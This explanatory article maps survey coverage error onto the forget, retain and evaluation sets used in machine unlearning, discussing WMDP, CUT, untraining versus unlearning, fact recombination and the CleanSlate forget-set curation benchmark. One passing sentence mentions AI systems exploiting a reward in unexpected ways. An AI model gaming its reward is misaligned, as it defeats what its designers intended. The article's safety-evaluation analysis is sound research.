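# Coverage error in the datasets used to remove and test what a language model knows

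## What coverage error is and how it enters unlearning and capability tests

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses particular data, knowledge or behaviour. A developer might want a large language model (a program trained on a great deal of text to predict and produce more of it) to lose what it learned about biological weapons but still answer ordinary biology questions. Nobody can write down everything such a concept covers, so developers use a finite set of documents to represent it when they change the model and a finite set of questions to represent it when they test the result. People who only want to know whether a model has a dangerous ability also rely on a finite set of questions.

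Either proxy can miss part of what the model learned or include material unrelated to the concept. Survey statisticians have the same problem with lists of people and call it coverage error.

### From target population to sample

A survey starts from a target population, which is everyone the conclusion should apply to, such as all the voters in a country. Because researchers cannot draw names directly from a population, they use a sampling frame, a list or procedure that produces names, such as an electoral register or a phone book. They draw a sample from the frame, and some of the people in the sample reply.

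*balance* (Sarig, Galili and Eilat, 2023), which describes a Meta software package for adjusting biased samples, attaches a separate error to each step. Coverage error is a mismatch between the population and the frame. Sampling error comes from questioning only some of the people on the frame, and nonresponse error comes from people who never reply. Survey researchers call the whole scheme total survey error, and measurement error belongs to a different branch of it. Measurement error arises when the right person answers but the wording or choice of question makes the answer a poor measure of what the researchers wanted to know.

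Coverage error has two forms, which Puts, Salgado and Daas define in the usual way in *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2024). Undercoverage means that some members of the population are missing from the frame; overcoverage means that the frame contains units from outside the population. In a 1989 definition reproduced in *Methodological Background* (2013), the survey methodologist Robert Groves wrote that people missing from the frame "never can be measured", even if the researchers question everyone on it.

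The same distinctions apply to tests of language models. If nobody wrote a question about some part of the subject, the test has a coverage error. If a tester draws 200 questions at random from a bank of 5,000 and happens to get easy ones, that is sampling error. If a model has learned the answer but picks the wrong letter because of the prompt's layout, that is measurement error. A refusal to answer roughly corresponds to nonresponse. Of these, only sampling error reliably shrinks as the number of questions grows.

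The standard cautionary example is the *Literary Digest* poll of 1936. The magazine, which had called the previous five American presidential elections correctly, sent ballots to ten million people asking them to choose between Franklin Roosevelt, the Democratic president, and Alfred Landon, his Republican challenger. The final returns, reproduced by History Matters, a teaching site at George Mason University, were 1,293,669 for Landon and 972,897 for Roosevelt. The magazine forecast that Landon would win with 57% of the popular vote. Roosevelt won with 62%, according to Sarig and colleagues. If the 2.27 million ballots had been a random draw from the electorate, the standard error on Roosevelt's 43% would have been about 0.03 percentage points, but the poll underestimated his share by 19 points.

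Most of the poll's error probably came from nonresponse, even though the poll is the textbook example of a bad frame. Only 24% of the people who received a ballot sent it back, and Sarig and colleagues cite research that traces most of the error to nonresponse, because voters who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more willing to mail a reply. The frame explanation is that the magazine took its names largely from telephone books and car registration lists, and in 1936 the people on those lists were mostly well-off and inclined to vote Republican. Lusinchi, in a study of the episode, calls this the "conventional explanation" and notes how many publications repeat it. The returned ballots alone cannot show how much each problem contributed, because they exclude both voters who were never on the list and voters who threw the ballot away.

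### The size of the bias

A little algebra gives the damage that undercoverage does to an average. Suppose the frame misses a share $W$ of the target population. Let $\bar Y_c$ be the average among the units it covers and $\bar Y_u$ the average among the units it misses. The average for the whole population is then

$$\bar Y = (1-W)\,\bar Y_c + W\,\bar Y_u .$$

Subtracting this from the covered average gives the coverage bias:

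$$\bar Y_c - \bar Y = W\,(\bar Y_c - \bar Y_u).$$

In words, the covered average is off by the uncovered share times the difference between the covered and uncovered averages.

Suppose a test covers 80% of a subject. After unlearning, a model answers 10% of the questions in the covered part and 60% of the questions in the missing 20%. Its true rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%, but the test gives 10%, so the model can answer twice as much as its developer believes. The formula gives the same error, 0.2 × (10% − 60%) = −10 percentage points.

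Suppose the developer responds by writing more questions from the same frame. Going from 100 questions to 10,000 cuts the standard error of the score from 3 percentage points to 0.3, which narrows the interval around the score. But the score still settles on the wrong value, 10%, because every new question comes from the covered part. The typical total error, which combines bias and chance (the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error), falls only from 10.4 points to 10.0.

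Overcoverage also distorts the score. If a tenth of the test is harmless general biology, and the model still answers 70% of those questions correctly but only 10% of the rest, it scores 16%. That is six points higher than its score on the hazardous questions alone.

The formula also shows that a gap in the frame does no harm if the model does equally well on covered and uncovered questions, because the bias is then zero however large $W$ is. It is reasonable to hope for this in a model that nobody has tampered with, but unlearning can make the model do worse on one part than the other. If the invented model answered 60% of the questions in both parts before unlearning, the test correctly gave 60%. The developer's documents had the same gap as the test, so the algorithm lowered the score on the covered part to 10% and left the uncovered part at 60%. The frame has not changed, but the test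 now gives 10%, which is half the true figure.

In practice, a test's makers rarely know $W$ or $\bar Y_u$, and it is also hard to say what $W$ means. Puts and colleagues retell the statistician W. Edwards Deming's example of a machine that makes bolts. One can ask how many bolts in a particular box are defective, or how many defective bolts the machine tends to produce. The bolts in the box are a finite population that someone could count. The expressions of a concept are more like the machine's output, because people can always write new questions about virology. "A fifth of the questions" therefore has a definite meaning only once someone decides how much each kind of question should count.

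### Forget set, retain set and evaluation set

Papers on unlearning seldom use survey terms, and the researchers who built these datasets mostly did not describe them that way, so the comparison from here on is an analogy.

An unlearning experiment normally needs three datasets. The forget set holds examples of what the model should lose. The retain set holds examples of what it should keep, because an algorithm that only removes knowledge will readily damage the whole model. The evaluation set holds the questions or tasks used to judge whether the removal worked, and is usually paired with a general test for side effects.

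Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the training text more probable. Gradient ascent instead adjusts them to make the forget-set text less probable, usually alongside ordinary training on the retain set. Preference-based unlearning adapts methods that train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. It treats the forget-set text as the worse answer, sometimes with a refusal as the better one, and also uses the retain set to limit the damage.

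A third approach acts on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, proposed a method of this kind called CUT, and its objective makes the role of the two datasets easy to see:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{forget}}}\big\|M_{\text{new}}(x) - (M_{\text{old}}(x) + c\,h)\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{retain}}}\big\|M_{\text{new}}(x) - M_{\text{old}}(x)\big\|^2$$

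$M(x)$ stands for the activations at one layer when the model reads text $x$, before (old) and after (new) the change. The vector $h$ is a direction that should represent ignorance of the subject. To compute it, the method gives the old model one prompt that casts it as a novice and another that casts it as an expert, then subtracts the expert activations from the novice activations. The constant $c$ sets the strength of the push, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on leaving everything else unchanged.

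Both averages include only the documents in the two sets. A text in neither set has no direct effect on the weights, so whether the model loses the knowledge in it depends on how far the effects of training on the two sets spread. Li and colleagues warn that if they specify the material to unlearn wrongly, "we will either delete too little or too much information". This is close to a definition of undercoverage and overcoverage in a forget set.

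### WMDP, a public proxy for hazardous knowledge

The same paper introduced WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which has become the common public benchmark for this kind of removal. Academics and technical consultants wrote its four-choice questions at a cost of more than $200,000. The name covers both questions for testing a model and documents for changing one, which are easy to confuse. Hugging Face's *WMDP Benchmark* page, where the makers distribute the data, lists them as separate datasets.

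The question set has shrunk since its release. According to the makers' notes, copied on the software index Ecosyste.ms, in April 2024 they fixed formatting faults and dropped some cybersecurity questions for length and some biology questions for "insufficient dual-use potential". The dropped biology questions were a small case of overcoverage. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) gives the current counts, and *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering training data, gives the exact size of the biology forget set.

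| Domain | Questions at release | Questions since April 2024 | Public forget set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 1,520 | 1,273 | 24,453 papers from PubMed, a biomedical database |
| Cybersecurity | 2,225 | 1,987 | about 1,000 items from GitHub, a code-hosting site |
| Chemistry | 412 | 408 | none |

Biology also has a retain set of 66,360 general papers. Li and colleagues instead used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in their own experiments because CUT worked better when the retain set differed sharply from the forget set. In November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* still used this arrangement, with the WMDP documents as its forget set, Wikitext as its retain set and the WMDP questions as its test.

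Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels of hazard: general science that a model should keep, expert knowledge that borders on the dangerous, and directly dangerous material. WMDP contains only the middle level. Its questions concern precursors, neighbours or components of the dangerous knowledge, and its makers hope that removing the middle level will also remove much of the top one. They had good reason to leave out the top level, since a public dataset of the most dangerous material would help an attacker. In survey terms, however, this design excludes the most important part of the target population from the sampling frame.

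They checked this using 122 biology questions that they had removed during screening as too sensitive to publish. Two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, scored about the same on these private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is encouraging evidence about the difference between covered and uncovered averages, which the bias formula uses. But the check is limited. With 122 questions and accuracy near 30%, the score has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The private questions also came from the same writing process as the public ones, so they can reveal a difference in hazard level but are unlikely to reveal a topic that none of the writers thought of.

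After CUT, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, so CUT had removed ordinary virology knowledge along with the hazardous kind. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the retain set, Wikitext, which gives the algorithm little indication of where to stop removing knowledge. The researchers had deliberately left chemistry out of the forget set, and the model kept most of its chemistry knowledge, with accuracy on the chemistry questions falling only from 44.2% to 40.5%.

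They also tested whether the biology and cybersecurity knowledge was still inside the models. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, on half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half. The probes recovered the right answers at only slightly better than chance. This is evidence against one kind of measurement error, in which a model still holds an answer but doesn't produce it. Because both halves came from WMDP, the result doesn't show whether the models still hold answers to questions outside it.

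The biology forget set also includes the papers from which the makers wrote the biology questions, so a paper they never came across may well be missing from both the documents and the questions. The removal and the test would then have the same gap, as in the invented example. It is hard for outsiders to tell how far this holds for WMDP because, as *Deep Ignorance* notes, the makers have not said which question came from which paper. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score on WMDP likely lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, while a high score does not prove a model unsafe. Undercoverage threatens the first inference, and they warn in their list of limitations that relying on WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning".

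### Survey ideas already in machine learning

Several researchers have brought survey methodology into machine learning, mostly to deal with other errors or other populations. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) make the most direct appeal to it in *Position*, where they argue that collecting labels for training data is much like running a survey. In both, people look at a prompt and choose an answer, and the results depend on accurate answers from a suitable range of people. They cite an experiment by Kern and colleagues in which splitting a labelling task across two screens instead of one led people to mark more tweets as hateful or offensive, and models trained on the two-screen labels performed better. Eckman and colleagues count model evaluation data among their "labels", so their advice also applies to tests. But the population they want to represent is the people who do the labelling.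 Follow-up work that Eckman (2025) presented keeps this focus and adjusts labels to match a population. They do not take up the separate problem of whether a set of documents or questions spans a subject.

*TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019), an error framework for online traces such as posts and searches, comes closer to it. Its example is a researcher who studies public opinion on a platform like Twitter. The platform serves as the sampling frame, so people who do not use it are missing from the start. The researcher then usually selects posts by keyword, which adds another error. A search for "Trump" picks up remarks about playing a trump card and misses posts that say only "the president". The researcher can remove irrelevant posts later, but has to repeat the collection to recover the missing ones. The same is true for anyone who builds a forget set by keyword search. However,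 the framework covers inferences about people, not a model's knowledge. Sen and colleagues also class keyword selection mainly as a measurement error, because they treat posts as evidence about a person's views and the person as the unit of the population.

Puts and colleagues extend total survey error, for use in official statistics, to supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Messing (2026) extends it to language-model testing in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, which splits the uncertainty in a benchmark score into its sources. On a set of safety items graded by other language models, the choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. In the safety application and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% too small.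 The framework covers reliability, meaning how much a score would change if the measurement were repeated with other graders, prompts or items. Messing explicitly leaves out whether the items cover what they are supposed to measure, because that is a question of validity and needs data from outside the benchmark.

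## Stating what the model should lose

Nobody can judge coverage until someone states the target population. If a developer wants to remove the influence of the papers in WMDP's biology forget set, those papers are the whole target and coverage is complete. But if the developer wants the model to lose hazardous biology knowledge, the same papers are only a sample of a much larger target and may miss a good part of it.

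### Four possible targets

The narrowest target is the influence of named documents, where the model should behave as if it had never trained on them. The forget set has full coverage if it contains all of those documents, including any duplicates in the training data. Listing them can be hard. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who asks a company to remove their images from the training data of an image generator. The request might cover only photos of that person alone, or also family photos, or even photos with the person in the background. Once the list is settled, the company can in principle retrain the model without those images, but outsiders may be unable to tell that it has. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a test in which researchers retrained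 models without one chosen example and then ran a membership inference attack, which guesses whether an example was in the training data. The attack failed to detect some of the deletions.

A publisher might instead want a model to stop reproducing a text, such as a novel or a song. Full coverage then means every protected passage, and a test would also need every kind of prompt that might produce one. Deleting the documents that contain the text may not be enough. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contain no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but they do contain people's own photographs from places like Disney World, and the model can still draw a recognisable Mickey. What counts as a copy is also a legal question. American courts ask whether a work is "substantially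 similar" to the original, and no program can determine that for every case.

When the target is the facts about a person or thing, full coverage means every fact that the model holds about it, in any wording. *FAME* (2025), a benchmark built on fictional actors, separates this from removing a few chosen facts, such as someone's contact details, while the model keeps the rest. Facts about one person are roughly countable, so researchers have started to measure how many of them a forget set includes. The result depends on which list of facts they use. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) uses a fixed target set of questions and answers. Its score matches each item in the forget set to the most similar item in the target set, keeps the best similarity for each target item, and divides the total by the size of the target set. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language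 Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) counts only facts that the model could state correctly before unlearning, and the better version of its method captured nearly 90% of them. If a model never learned half of the facts on a list, these two measures will give quite different figures. The share of facts included seems to matter, because in *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), forget sets that included fewer of an entity's facts led to weaker removal.

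The broadest target is a whole concept or capability, which is what WMDP is for. Full coverage would mean every expression of it, including ones nobody has written yet. Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman to show how a developer could remove too little or too much. The developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman they can find and still leave in photos of people in Halloween costumes. Or they could delete everything about comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form, which might well work but would remove far more than Spiderman. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, explain that capabilities are the hardest case because they can come from a combination of ordinary skills, such as language understanding and reasoning, so there may be no particular training examples to trace them to.

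### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that researchers have been using one word for two problems. Let $D$ be the training data, $\mathcal{A}$ the training procedure and $S$ the forget set. An algorithm $\mathcal{U}$ takes the trained model $\mathcal{A}(D)$ and the forget set and returns a changed model. The two problems differ in which retrained model the result should match:

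$$\text{Untraining:}\quad \mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D),S,D)\approx \mathcal{A}(D\setminus S)$$

$$\text{Unlearning:}\quad \mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D),S,D)\approx \mathcal{A}(D\setminus S^{\text{full}}),\qquad S\subseteq S^{\text{full}}\subset D$$

$S^{\text{full}}$ contains all the training examples that capture some behaviour or concept, and the forget set $S$ contains representative examples of it. Untraining therefore matches a model retrained without $S$, while unlearning, in this narrower sense, matches one retrained without any of $S^{\text{full}}$.

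The sign ≈ needs some care, because training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the documents) and two runs on the same data give different weights. The comparison is between two distributions of models. For untraining, a standard definition from 2021 requires that for every set $R$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D\setminus S)\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D),S,D)\in R]+\delta,$$

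and that the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, it is hard to tell which of the two procedures produced a given model. Triantafillou and colleagues deliberately leave the measure of closeness open for unlearning.

They illustrate the difference with a dataset of shapes. The original model predicts every shape correctly, and the forget set consists of two circles and one star. After perfect untraining, the model still gets the two circles right, because many other circles remain in the training data and it can learn about circles from those. It gets the star wrong, because few other stars remain. After perfect unlearning of the behaviour "being a circle or a star", the model gets all circles and stars wrong, including the ones outside the forget set, and still gets the other shapes right. (The illustration assumes that a model which never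 saw a circle or star would fail on them.)

The star and the circles differ in how much the model memorised them. An example's memorisation score is usually the probability that the model predicts its label after training on all the data, minus the same probability after training on everything except that example. If a photo of a cat is labelled "chair", a model will predict "chair" only if it trained on that photo, so the score is high. An ordinary circle scores close to zero. If every example in a forget set is like the circles, and removing them together barely affects anything else, the right way to untrain the set is to leave the model unchanged. Unlearning the concept from the same forget set would require a large change to the model.

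This distinction affects which tests make sense. A membership inference attack on the forget set is a reasonable check of untraining, but a model could pass it and still retain knowledge of the whole subject from other documents. Triantafillou and colleagues discuss a 2025 finding in which models stopped producing the exact sentences in the forget set but still produced paraphrases with the same information. That may be a success if the goal was only to stop the recitation, but it is a failure if the goal was to remove the facts.

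In survey terms, untraining treats the forget set as the whole population, and unlearning treats it as a sample from one. An algorithm that works well for untraining can do very badly at unlearning. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments by Goel and colleagues on removing the effects of corrupted training data. Algorithms built for cases where the developer has found all the corrupted examples failed "catastrophically" when the developer had found only some of them. The forget set undercovered the corrupted data, and the algorithms didn't generalise to the examples it missed. Triantafillou and colleagues write that it is still an open question how large $S$ has to be relative to $S^{\text{full}}$.

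### When nobody can list the full set

Triantafillou and colleagues admit that their definition of unlearning is conceptual, because developers may be unable to specify $S^{\text{full}}$. They also point out that when $S$ is only part of $S^{\text{full}}$, it does not determine a unique behaviour. For example, a forget set of 500 papers about dangerous viruses could represent hazardous virology, virology, or scientific papers in general. An algorithm that removed any of the three would have generalised from the forget set, but the developer's intended generalisation cannot be determined from the 500 papers.

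Calling a forget set "representative" means little until someone states what it should represent. A survey statistician would have similar trouble judging a list of 500 names without knowing the intended population, since the list might be a good sampling frame for one town but a poor one for the whole country.

In principle, $S^{\text{full}}$ is a finite population, like the bolts in Deming's box, because it contains only examples from the training data. But someone still has to decide which documents count as examples. Most research on language models also starts from a model that somebody else trained, so the researchers can't search the training data, and their forget set may not be part of it. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest that one could broaden the definition to allow for this. They exclude general capabilities, such as detecting edges in images, because a model may learn these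 from so many different examples that there is no natural subset to leave out.

Barez and colleagues think developers will have to specify the target over several rounds, much as reward designers revise a reward after an AI system finds an unexpected way to exploit it. The target grows each time someone discovers a new way a harmful capability can appear, so a forget set that looked complete last year may now have a gap even though nobody has changed it.

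### The dispute over the word

In *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) propose that "machine unlearning" should mean only dataset-defined deletion, in which someone specifies the forget set exactly and the result should match a model retrained without it. Triantafillou and colleagues call this untraining rather than unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No would call other work suppression, editing, refusal or alignment, for example, and would count WMDP as a test of capability suppression.

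Their main reason is that the other targets come from a policy, which the training data cannot determine. A request to forget bomb-making could cover just step-by-step instructions, or it could include a good deal of chemistry. "Forget Stephen King" could mean his biography, his books, quotations from them or discussion of the films. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, it is unclear whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France.

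They also worry about what researchers accept as evidence of forgetting. Many benchmarks count a model as having forgotten something when it fails to give the reference answer, so a model that refuses every question scores very well. But a model retrained without the forget set might still answer some of the questions from other documents. A failure to answer can also hide what the data taught. In one of their examples, a company trains a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by another company's model, and later has to make its model unlearn that data. The model may stop answering the questions in the dataset yet remain better at mathematics because of it. Under their definition, the model must lose that improvement too, unless a model retrained without the data would also have had it.

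Both papers argue that researchers should state which problem they are solving and choose a matching test. Both also treat a privacy request to delete someone's data as a case for retraining without exactly that data. They disagree about whether removing a concept is a retraining problem. Triantafillou and colleagues think it is, with $S^{\text{full}}$ in place of $S$. Yoon and colleagues think it is a matter of deciding what a model should do and checking that it does so.

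Yoon and colleagues seem right about where the difficulty lies. $\mathcal{A}(D\setminus S^{\text{full}})$ is a precise reference only after someone has decided which examples belong in $S^{\text{full}}$, which is the policy choice they describe. But their stricter usage gives little help to a developer worried about weapons, because a model can meet their definition perfectly and still have the dangerous ability if the remaining documents teach the same thing. The broader reference also indicates how much ignorance to expect. A model that never saw a hazardous paper might still answer some of the test questions from general biology, so a chance-level score isn't automatically the right goal. Yoon and colleagues call it a reasonable compromise to keep "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, provided each qualifier comes with a definite guarantee.

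### Dual use and recombination

Some researchers doubt that any forget set, however well chosen, could remove a dangerous capability cleanly. One reason is that the same knowledge has good and bad uses. Barez and colleagues note that a model without detailed knowledge of security vulnerabilities may also fail to recognise and avoid them. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that unlearning ignores context, so a legitimate researcher loses the knowledge along with everyone else. The second reason is technical. According to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), hazardous and harmless tasks share vocabulary and lines of reasoning, so changes aimed at one spread to the other. Its proposed method uses harmless questions from the same field to find the part of the model's activations to protect.

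After unlearning, a model that can reason may also work out a removed fact from other facts it still knows. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *Harry Potter*. A model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still infer it from knowing that they have the same parents. To prevent this, a developer has to remove one of the facts about their parents, damage the model's ability to reason, or somehow teach it not to draw this one conclusion. If the developer removes a fact, a user can still supply it in the prompt.

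Because of recombination, a forget set can't always avoid both kinds of coverage error. If it contains only C, it omits other knowledge that leads to C. If it also contains A, it includes a harmless fact that the developer wanted to keep.

Wang and colleagues measured this trade-off on two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. For each model, they took a graph of *Harry Potter* facts that the model knew and picked the 100 supported by the most chains of other facts. They then compared three forget sets: the 100 targets alone, the targets plus every supporting fact found by a search, and the targets plus a "minimum cut", the smallest selection of facts that breaks every chain the search found. The table gives their results for a preference-based algorithm with a retain set. The score for broken chains runs from 0, where the supporting facts are as strong as before, to 1, where every chain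 has lost a link. The other score is the share of nearby, unrelated facts on which the model's answer stayed the same.

| Forget set | Qwen: chains broken | Qwen: nearby facts kept | Gemma: chains broken | Gemma: nearby facts kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targets only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.583 | 0.844 |

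The size of the trade-off varies a lot. On Qwen, the minimum cut broke most of the chains and lowered the score on nearby facts by about six points. On Gemma, it left many chains intact, while removing every supporting fact badly damaged the model's knowledge of the surrounding story. When that removal used plain gradient ascent and no retain set, Gemma's score on a general reasoning test also fell to zero.

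The minimum cut also depends on finding the chains. The search found at least one valid chain for 96% of the targets on Qwen and 93% on Gemma. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of targets on Qwen from 50 to 200, the average score for broken chains fell from 0.99 to 0.73. They suspect this is partly because the search missed more of the chains for the added targets.

Extending this experiment's results to weapons would be a big step. The score records whether the supporting facts survive, but doesn't show that the model would combine them. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), a benchmark of questions that take several steps of reasoning, notes that earlier tests of this kind mostly used simple chains, and family relations in a novel are a very simple case. Nobody has a comparable graph for a capability like designing a pathogen. Barez and colleagues write that a model might find new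 routes to a dangerous chemical after losing the known ones, but this is a possibility, not an experimental result.

The evidence so far supports the claim that removal damages other knowledge, mostly in neighbouring areas, but not the stronger claim that removal is impossible. In the WMDP experiments, for example, CUT removed ordinary virology along with the hazardous kind but left most other knowledge intact. Some developers would accept that loss in a model that won't be used for virology. Recombination is also limited, because a model can rebuild only what its remaining knowledge implies. If a measurement appears in one paper and nothing else points to it, the model can't recover it by reasoning alone. The argument is therefore weaker for isolated facts than for broad skills. Barez and colleagues accordingly consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning, since the target there is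 specific and identifiable data.

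## Finding the documents for a forget set

A publisher who wants a model to stop reciting a song can name the song, but an unlearning algorithm needs examples to train on, and somebody has to find them. Most unlearning research skips this step because the benchmarks come with a forget set. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) studies the step on its own and calls it forget set curation. It defines a curator as a procedure that takes the request, the text of the requested works, the model and a large collection of documents. The curator returns a forget set, and sometimes a retain set, for the unlearning algorithm. In survey terms, the collection and the search method together act as the sampling frame.

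They chose a fairly narrow target. The model should stop reproducing a work word for word but still know facts about it, and still be able to recite everything nobody asked it to forget.

### How a song spreads through training data

To test whether a model can reproduce a work, Jha and colleagues cut the text into overlapping windows. Each window has 100 characters that serve as the prompt, followed by the next 100 characters, and a new window starts every ten characters. A window is extractable if the model gives the exact continuation $z$ a probability of at least 0.001 after the prompt $x$:

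$$P(z\mid x)=P(z_1\mid x)\times P(z_2\mid x,z_1)\times\cdots\times P(z_m\mid x,z_1,\dots,z_{m-1})\ \ge\ 0.001$$

Here $z_1$ to $z_m$ are the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the continuation in order. A probability of one in a thousand is a demanding threshold because it is a product over every token. If the continuation has 25 tokens, the model has to give each correct token a probability of about 76% on average. At that threshold, someone who sampled 1,000 continuations would have a 63% chance of seeing the exact text at least once.

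A work's corpus footprint is the set of passages in the training data that can support such a continuation. Nobody can observe a footprint directly, so the researchers used Infini-gram mini, a tool that counts exact matches in very large collections, to measure literal overlap. At each word of a song, they looked for the longest run of words that also occurs in the collection. They then calculated the share of the song's words that fall inside a matching run of at least $n$ words.

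One of their examples is "Never Gonna Give You Up". They searched for its lyrics in the midtraining data of Olmo 3, a family of open models with public training data. Midtraining is a later stage of training on selected material. Matching runs of five or more words covered 94.2% of the song, and runs of 25 or more covered 56.4%. The matches came from at least 147 documents. The lyrics also appear in unexpected places, including a Python file, a newspaper report about a flash mob, a programming answer that uses them as filler text and a review of a sandwich. A curator that collected only lyrics pages would miss all of these.

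Short matches are weak evidence of copying, since any large collection contains many ordinary five-word phrases. Nearly all the works in the search (98.6%) had at least one such match, so the 25-word figure is more informative. However, a changed capital letter or line break interrupts a match, and the measure doesn't count paraphrases or translations.

A footprint can form within a month. Morgan Wallen released "Smile" on 31 December 2024, and in the January 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, matching runs of at least 50 words already covered the whole song. Some of those runs had over 10,000 matches.

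A new song can also contain older text. "Red Terror" by The Weeknd came out after the cutoff date of the Olmo data, but about 20% of its words fall in runs of seven or more words that also appear in that data, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. Idioms and stock phrases have the same effect on a smaller scale. Including the poem in the forget set may make the model lose a text that the publisher has no claim to, but if the poem is left out, the model may still be able to produce those lines of the song.

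### The CleanSlate benchmark

Jha and colleagues built the CleanSlate benchmark to compare curators by their effects on the model. It has 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 annual charts for 1970 to 2025 and 50 books, mostly from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. It also has 12,088 factual questions about their contents, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep, to check that the model keeps its knowledge of the works. Six existing tests measure damage to other abilities, such as mathematics, reasoning, reading and coding.

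The tests covered six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each request named 50 works to forget, all of which the model could partly recite, meaning at least 5% of a work's windows were extractable. Only 38 works met this condition for Olmo-3-7B. The model was supposed to keep all the other works.

Two of the four curators used BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. One searched a subset of Olmo 3's pretraining data, and the other searched its midtraining data. For each work, both took the 100 highest-ranked segments, cut them into the same 100-plus-100-character windows and kept at most 128 windows, spread over many documents so that one repeated source could not fill the set. The third curator looked for exact substrings of the work in the midtraining data. The fourth used every window of the requested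 works themselves. The researchers call this curator evaluation-aware and treat it as a check on the evaluation rather than a practical method, since its forget set consists of the test passages.

The table gives results for SimNPO, a preference-based unlearning algorithm, averaged over the six models. The first two columns of figures show the percentage fall in extractable windows. The last two show changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

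| Curator | Requested works | Works to keep | Questions about the works | Other abilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25, pretraining data | 21.4% | 23.4% | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| BM25, midtraining data | 20.5% | 26.1% | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Exact substrings, midtraining data | 21.6% | 26.2% | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Evaluation-aware | 99.4% | 86.3% | −6.5 | −5.5 |

On average, all three searches did slightly more damage to the works that the model should have kept than to the requested ones, but results varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-8B lost more than half of its extractable windows from works to keep and at most 29% from the requested works, while Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B barely changed. Only Olmo-3-32B clearly lost more from the requested works, by 8 to 12 points. Both collections came from Olmo 3's training data, so for four of the six models the curators were searching documents that another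 developer had chosen. That may explain some of the weak results, but it can't explain the result for Olmo-3-7B.

The evaluation-aware curator's forget sets removed almost everything requested, but also most of what the model should have kept. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, accuracy fell by 15.9 points on average and by 37.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-8B lost 21.9 points on the factual questions about the works. The comparison with the searches isn't quite fair, because the evaluation-aware forget sets had between about 8,000 and 67,000 windows and the others had between about 2,400 and 6,400. Each run made one pass through its forget set, so the evaluation-aware runs trained for longer, which may explain some of their effect.

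The results also depend heavily on the unlearning algorithm. Jha and colleagues reused the same forget sets with two other algorithms on the three smallest models they tested this way. UNDIAL trains the model to match the outputs of a frozen copy of itself, with the score of the correct next token lowered. RMU, which Li and colleagues developed as the successor to CUT, pushes the model's activations on forget-set text towards a random vector. Each cell in the table below gives the fall in extractable windows, first for the requested works and then for the works to keep.

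| Curator | SimNPO | UNDIAL | RMU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25, pretraining data | 10.5% / 18.7% | 98.2% / 83.5% | 32.8% / 35.5% |
| Exact substrings | 7.9% / 20.6% | 84.5% / 79.0% | 34.8% / 44.3% |
| Evaluation-aware | 100% / 84.9% | 100% / 84.1% | 67.5% / 66.1% |

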